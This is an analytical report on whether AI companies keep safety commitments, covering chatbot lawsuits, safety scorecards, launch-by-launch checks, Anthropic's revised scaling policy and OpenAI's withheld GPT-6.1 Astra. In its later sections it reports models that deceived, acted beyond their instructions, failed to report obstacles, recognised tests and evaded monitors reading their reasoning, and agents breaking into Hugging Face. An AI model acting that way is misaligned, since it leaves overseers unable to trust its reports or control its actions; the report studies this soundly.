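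These delays count against the prediction that companies respond quickly when the people harmed are their own users. Unlike a programmer whose coding tool gets worse, a teenager attached to a chatbot may use it more as the harm grows, and parents often don't know what the conversations contain. Usage figures can therefore show no sign of a problem until a lawsuit is filed.

### Disagreement and selective quotation

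Companies can fairly reply that internal disagreement is normal. Some engineers want more time before almost any launch, and after a disaster, lawyers look for the engineers whose warnings proved right. To judge whether an objection was informative, we would need to know how often staff objected before launches that went well.

Suppose that one launch in ten leads to serious harm, and that staff objected before 60% of those.

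| Invented figures | Staff objected before harmful launches | Staff objected before other launches | Chance of serious harm after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff object to about half of all launches | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| Staff seldom object to safe launches | 60% | 5% | 57% |

Executives who overrule an objection are ignoring very little information in the first row, but in the second they are accepting a more than even chance of harm. Lawsuits tend to provide evidence only for the first column of percentages, because launches that harm no one don't lead to lawsuits.

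Selective quotation is also a problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the Raines had used "selective portions" of their son's chats. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which published the coordination papers, cautioned that the plaintiffs' motion was "a partisan presentation". The opening summary of the Raines' complaint, for example, quotes the Model Spec's instruction to stay in the conversation but omits the instruction, in the same passage, to offer crisis resources and encourage people to seek support. The complaint gives the full text 25 pages later.

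OpenAI's own figure is selective too. The family's lawyers say Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April. If so, 100 referrals over several months would equal about a third of one day's chats. A fairer comparison would use only the conversations about self-harm, but outsiders can't make it because OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, as The Decoder reported.

The defence that the documents show only normal internal disagreement works best for GPT-4o's testing week, when staff argued over a schedule and expected the model to pass. It does not fit Meta's rulebook, because the passage about children was in the company's approved rules rather than in a worried engineer's email. Meta's defenders have to explain why so many reviewers let it through.

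## Scorecards and launch-by-launch checks of company commitments

In July 2023, well before Meta's staff approved those chatbot rules, Meta and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which mentioned "protecting children". Researchers have since scored companies on such promises, and a watchdog group has checked particular launches against companies' own rules. A forecaster could use these scores if companies that keep more of their promises also handle incidents better.

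### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. All four settled the rest together. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, so the scores are reasonably reliable, but the indicators' wording left a lot of room for interpretation.

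OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, the average can't have been above 21%.)

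A low score does not necessarily mean a company did little. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could safely disclose more than they do, since at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security.

Companies could also earn points without doing much. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew about this conflict but credited any constructive step because the commitment did not say what protecting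 children would involve. The Wall Street Journal reported on Meta's chatbots and minors about four months after the period their evidence covered.

None of the 30 indicators covers what a company does after its product fails. The closest cover payments to outsiders who report flaws and the sharing of information about risks. The total score therefore measures how well companies document their precautions.

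Single indicators may be more informative than the total. OpenAI missed only five of the 30, but one of them was reporting its models' limitations. An observer who noticed this might have doubted OpenAI's May 2025 promise to explain the known limitations of updates, a promise it soon mostly dropped. But with so many indicators, it is easy to find one that seems predictive in hindsight.

### The AI Safety Index

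The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies using expert judgement instead of a checklist. The institute is a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for the two areas most relevant to incidents and promises.

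| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

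This edition adds an indicator on major safety incidents, which covers whether a company disclosed the harm and corrected its cause. No other scorecard discussed here comes as close to measuring incident handling, but readers can't see how companies did on it. The indicator is one of nine under current harms, alongside benchmark results, privacy and military use. Each expert could weight the nine as they liked, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

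The evidence it gave the experts is more useful than the grades. In one case, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could open a DeepSeek database holding more than a million records, including users' chats. Someone locked the database within about half an hour of Wiz's first messages, but DeepSeek never replied to them.

OpenAI's most serious case in the Index concerns an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the conversations and recommended telling the police, but the company decided the account did not show a credible or imminent plan. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect. After the shooting, Altman apologised, and OpenAI made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. It told the institute that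 it had formal plans for handling incidents and could roll back a model worldwide, as it had with GPT-4o. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

The company with the second-highest grade tightened its procedure only after people had died, while a company with an F closed its leak within the hour. This is weak evidence about which company is more responsible, because closing a database is much easier than deciding when to report a customer to the police. But it does show that the overall grade is a poor guide to how fast a company will act in a particular case.

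The most detailed preparations in the incident section are listed under Alibaba Cloud and include a live emergency drill, a 24-hour duty roster, and a rollback that takes at most 12 hours. The section cites the company survey for these, but Alibaba did not answer the survey. The preparations may belong to Z.ai, which did answer and which the institute credits with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

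The institute concludes that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match how the companies behave, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This conclusion is closely related to whether launch assurances predict incident handling, but it is the panel's overall impression. Nobody tested whether knowing the commitments would have improved a forecast of how the companies handled incidents.

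Such grades call for caution. The institute warns that it cannot verify what companies report or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views about AI. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a company could reject that statement and still fix its products promptly. Chinese companies work under binding rules and may have less reason to publish voluntary policies, although the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this.

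Experts can notice when a promise isn't binding. The panel marked OpenAI down, for example, because its leaders can override its safety advisory group. A yes-or-no rubric based only on whether such a group existed would have missed this.

### Three launches by Google and xAI

A commitment about how to launch a model applies at a known time, so outsiders can check it at each launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to the White House to report on its models' capabilities and safety. It said the release was experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. The commitment set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had complied. But people were already using the model during those weeks, when its risks were new and they had the least information about them.

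Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes checks by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

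When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, Google said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update, and that the public had used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

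The inference is plausible but not certain. Longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the underlying model, though it is harder to explain a jump of more than 50 points that way. Google's second answer is also a reasonable defence if true, because the sentence in its framework commits it to running evaluations but not to publishing them. Outsiders can't check that defence without seeing the evaluations.

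xAI's rule was much clearer. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This test checks whether a model, when a prompt pushes it to lie, contradicts the answers it gives in neutral settings. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, the company said that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

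xAI had chosen MASK itself a week earlier, though it could fairly say that MASK is a strange test for a coding model, which rarely has to answer questions about its beliefs. Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models in the rule. She argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, which is how many programmers use coding models.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it meets the limit only if it measures lying.) That complied with the rule, by a margin too small to mean much. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would often move the result by a point or two. The limit was also very lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half of the test's cases and still pass.

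### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, committed the company to put certain safeguards in place if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way, and to pause if it could not. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now lists the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. For itself, it promises to publish regular Risk Reports and a "Roadmap" of safety goals, which it may revise.

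Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thinks a company that pauses alone achieves little, because some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm the public, since there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. For example, Anthropic added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

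Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old rules risked distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop developing AI, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. The safeguards required at those thresholds included protecting model weights from government-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have such protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

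Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's official case similarly, saying that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Another argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment whenever they like. A third said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Someone, apparently Karnofsky, replied that this was probably partly true,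 but that few critics had specified who had promised what. In his post, Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions and had specifically mentioned the case where competitors did not adopt similar rules. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Some critics said they had expected this. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of that article, asked readers to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. One reader sensibly asked where he had said so beforehand. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht did make such a prediction in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will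 easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

Their forecast was based on incentives, not on Anthropic's wording, and it matches the prediction that companies rewrite burdensome promises before they break them. The commitment put little burden on Anthropic while its models were far from the higher thresholds, and Anthropic changed the text when it expected to reach them soon. The penalty seems to have been small, at least on the scorecards. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the commitment, and one of its experts wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ from the previous edition and still had the highest grade for its safety framework. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which probably made Anthropic's change look less unusual.

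The old policy may still have changed what Anthropic did when the cost was moderate. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would have been without it. That work needed many busy teams to cooperate, and a publicly declared goal made it easier to get their help. This is an insider's opinion, with no comparison to show what would have happened otherwise, but it supports the idea that employees can use a public promise to hold their own company to it. He does not think any leading company would have paused for long because of such a policy. (In November 2026, Anthropic did choose to delay training its next model.)

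### Whether the new reports are candid

Karnofsky also expected that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports once their conclusions could no longer trigger a drastic penalty. The report it published in August 2026 gives some evidence for and against this.

Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, while the filters were still off for contractors, Karnofsky had described the work that included them as a partial success. It is debatable whether this broke a promise, since contractors are not the general public, but outsiders would probably never have learned of it if Anthropic had kept quiet. Mowshowitz admitted in *Anthropic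 Risk Report* to having wrongly doubted the value of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about how much AI was speeding up its own research. In the public version, it wrote that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

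The difference matters because Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold at two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

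In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low. But it concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was accurate by the central estimate, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about. Evidently, there was still some temptation to report models as below a threshold even after the commitment to pause was removed.

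We know about the private estimate only because Anthropic showed it to METR. Anthropic also gave METR extensive internal data, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had also faulted the report for February because it overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A company that shares nothing with reviewers avoids this kind of criticism, so a longer list of known faults can be a sign of openness.

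### Kept, reinterpreted, ignored or rewritten

The table sorts these promises by what became of them.

| Promise | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish Risk Reports | Published one in August 2026, but understated the acceleration of its research | Kept |
| xAI: no release above 50% on MASK (Grok 4.1 Thinking) | Released it at 49% | Kept, barely |
| Google: report on new models (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Called the release experimental and published the card about three weeks late | Reinterpreted |
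| Google: evaluate much stronger updates (Deep Think) | Relied at first on tests of an earlier model | Reinterpreted |
| xAI: no release above 50% on MASK (Grok Code Fast 1) | Released it at 71.9% | Ignored |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Removed the commitment before it required a pause | Rewritten |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: similar pledges to pause | Weakened or dropped them | Rewritten |

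Grok Code Fast 1 is a borderline case because xAI did offer an interpretation of its rule. It belongs under "ignored" because the number was far over the limit and xAI announced the exception only when it needed one. No company in the table admitted to breaking a promise. Google and xAI each said the rule did not apply in the way critics thought, and OpenAI did much the same in February 2026 when it called its framework's wording ambiguous after launching GPT-5.3-Codex.

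Anthropic and xAI kept promises when this required a document or a slightly better test score, while promises that could have stopped a company's main work disappeared. This fits the view that whether companies keep a promise depends on how burdensome it is. However, the table can't show how often companies keep their promises, because The Midas Project looks for violations and launches that follow the rules don't make the news. Estimating a rate would require checking every launch covered by a framework, including the uneventful ones.

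### Whether high scorers handled incidents better

The AI Safety Index isn't a fair test of this question for past incidents, because its experts already knew about them when they graded the companies. For example, they knew about Grok's sexualised images when they gave xAI an F for current harms, so any match between that grade and xAI's response partly reflects what they already knew. The July 2026 grades would be a fair test only for incidents that happened after the grading.

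The White House scores are better in this respect, since the evidence for them ended in December 2024. But among the companies they cover, we have dated records of what the company changed after a later failure only for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Even ranking these three by speed of response is difficult. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o much faster than Anthropic published its post-mortem on Claude's bugs. Meta was among the fastest of the three if we count its first limit on sexual role-play with minors as its response, but by far the slowest if we count its later suspension of teenagers' access to characters.

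The scored companies in these case histories are also too similar. All of them, including Google and Microsoft, scored between 67% and 83%. Companies with much lower scores, such as Apple and Palantir, do not appear, perhaps because fewer people use their chatbots or because reporters pay them less attention.

A company's responses also vary between incidents. xAI froze Grok the same day in July 2025 but responded much more slowly to the undressing images in January 2026, and a single grade cannot predict both responses. A useful comparison would need several incidents of similar severity from each company, all later than the scores. Even with five companies, the result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if ranking them by average response time gave the same order as ranking them by score, with at most one neighbouring pair swapped.

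## Releases withheld, delayed or limited in 2026

Most of the promises on those scorecards required little more than staff time from a company. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned product and Anthropic postponed training one of its own. Such announcements are costly signals in Spence's sense, so how useful they are to a forecaster depends on what each company gave up.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

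OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. (A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend.) OpenAI supported this generic claim with some figures. It reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given to its programming agent, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was also more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope.

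OpenAI also announced two measures that had drawbacks for the company. It said it was monitoring customers' use of the model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools, at "significant compute cost", and it initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI described these precautions as stronger than those it had in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

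According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI qualified its claims six days after the launch. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to also consider the model's remaining failures, its awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. This was candid, but anyone who read only the launch page would have missed it.

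### Which bar GPT-6.1 Astra missed

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Deception and exceeding instructions matter more in a model that people leave to work alone.

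The bar was therefore about behaviour in alignment tests, and was apparently separate from the dangerous-capability thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI held back a model that misbehaved, but it will evidently release a very capable one with safeguards. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity and High for both self-improvement and biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

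We don't know how badly a model has to behave before OpenAI withholds it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Barez welcomed the decision to halt the rollout but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

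The decision matches OpenAI's May 2025 promise to let problems such as deception block a launch. It is the best evidence so far that the company has kept a safety promise when it conflicted with the release schedule.

However, OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Altman had joined calls for slower AI development earlier that month, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had also just advertised GPT-6 Astra as the world's most aligned model, so releasing a more deceptive successor would have been embarrassing. The launch claim may therefore have made OpenAI more likely to withhold the successor, even though it included no promise to withhold later models.

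OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper reported it, so we can't tell whether the company would have announced it otherwise. Nobody can calculate how often companies shelve models, because they may not have disclosed every case.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra sometime in October, so customers got a new top model 17 to 47 days later than planned. The company also lost whatever it had spent on the shelved model, although it may have reused some of that work.

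OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with better results on demanding work at lower cost and covers safety and alignment near the end, just before pricing. OpenAI's alignment claims are more modest than those it made in September. It said the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

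That weakness is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Baronchelli had said that accurate reporting includes telling users about actions the model could not complete. The new model did worse at this than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though it may still have done far better than GPT-6.1 Astra. Publishing all three models' scores on the same tests would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or lowered its standard for release.

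Even good scores would leave some doubt. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Barez had also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. According to Keverenge, OpenAI was still improving the model at the last minute, so outsiders would need to know whether the alignment tests covered the final version.

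### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Three of these steps delay the company's own work.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is "at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said the company was not responding to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

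Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful use. Amodei admitted that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CyberScoop describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release, but Amodei's text applies them to training the next model. The release pause has no date.

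The third step is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before companies use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

Anthropic delayed a model even though it had removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy nine months earlier. But the company can plan around a six-week delay, whereas the old commitment could have required a pause of several years.

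### What the delays cost and how much they slow AI

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work such as alignment and security, after moving dozens earlier, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

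Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't prove that the delay did no financial harm, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had circulated over the weekend. But if investors reward such announcements, careless companies can also make them without hurting their share price.

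The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

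The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI increasingly speeds up AI research, the group expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60-to-90-day wait, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. That calculation generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland describes these longer estimates as highly uncertain.

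These figures measure the time the public gains, which can differ greatly from what Anthropic loses. A six-week delay might lose the company many customers but slow dangerous capabilities by only a weekend. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, agreed with China, and would count the training delay as a small contribution even if it was expensive for Anthropic.

### Publicity, regulation and the replies

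Anthropic had good reason to want favourable publicity. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, 11 days before the essay, and that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case it gave up nothing by delaying.

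Other commenters replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that the company would be foolish to lose people's trust for so small a gain. Employees could expose a fake training pause more easily than a premature decision that the filters were good enough.

Some also suspect that companies announce restraint to shape the rules they will have to follow. Barez, discussing OpenAI's decision, worried about companies "capturing regulation for their benefit". Amodei, however, proposes some rules that would be inconvenient for Anthropic. He wants the government to be able to block model releases and training runs, and he thinks states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him opposing weaker liability for harm caused by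 companies. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Still, Anthropic could afford mandatory testing and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor could, so the rules could help it even if Amodei is sincere.

Motives matter less to a forecaster than consequences. A company that delays a model for publicity may still feel bound to finish the delay, because ending it early would bring worse publicity. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when it hurt the company in the near term and sometimes hasn't, which suggests judging each promise by its terms.

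### What would show that the promises bind

| Decision | When it ends | Who judges | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | No condition announced | OpenAI | Whether the model is released, and how its scores compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's if OpenAI publishes them |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | January at the earliest, if it is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic | The start date, if staff or evaluators confirm it |
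| Anthropic pauses general release | When the misuse filters are good enough | Anthropic | Whether a new frontier model goes on general release, and any test results published with it |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | After 14 days for each model | Anthropic | Very little without access to internal records |

The 14-day wait has the clearest terms, but it happens entirely inside Anthropic, which could end the experiment without breaking a promise. The end of the release pause will be visible to the public, but nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic met the condition for ending it. Amodei wrote that he hopes to "formalize" the voluntary steps over time. For the filters, that could mean publishing a required success rate against a fixed set of attacks and letting an outside laboratory run the test.

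According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They could confirm when pretraining began and when researchers first used each new model, if their access covers those records and Anthropic lets them publish what they find. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in November.

Anthropic has said it could extend the training delay if it is not satisfied by January. Starting on time would be weak evidence, since a company that had planned a six-week gap anyway would do the same. A further delay while a competitor launched a stronger model would be much better evidence, especially if Anthropic said which security or alignment goal it had missed. A comparable test for OpenAI would come if another top model that customers wanted failed its alignment tests, preferably after OpenAI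 had published the pass mark.

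## When an assurance becomes legally enforceable

No law requires Anthropic to finish its 14-day waits, or OpenAI to publish the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. But a company can face a lawsuit or a fine over some of its other safety statements. A legal penalty raises L in the condition C < p × L, where L is what the company loses when outsiders notice a breach. Investigators can also raise p, the chance that anyone notices, by demanding documents.

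### Deceptive claims and puffery

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company meant to.

Vague praise usually doesn't violate the ban on deceptive claims. Lawyers call it puffery, a boast so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Microsoft's "responsible by design" is probably puffery, as is OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model in the world, taken alone. But OpenAI's comparison of Astra's misbehaviour with an earlier model's could be deceptive if the figures behind it were wrong. Specific assurances therefore carry more legal risk for a company than generic ones.

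The FTC has acted against several companies over claims about AI. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Two months later the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how reliably the scanners found weapons. One scanner had missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv paid no fine but agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

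Both cases concerned what a product could do when the company sold it. A promise about future conduct is harder to punish as deception, because a company can make it honestly and later change its mind. The FTC sometimes avoids this problem by having a company accept a binding order. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

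### California's case against OpenAI

The largest test of AI safety assurances under deception law began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, it will find it hard to explain why, by its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

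Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, the two entities would owe $400,000 between them. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated at $1,250 for each misleading communication about pelvic mesh.

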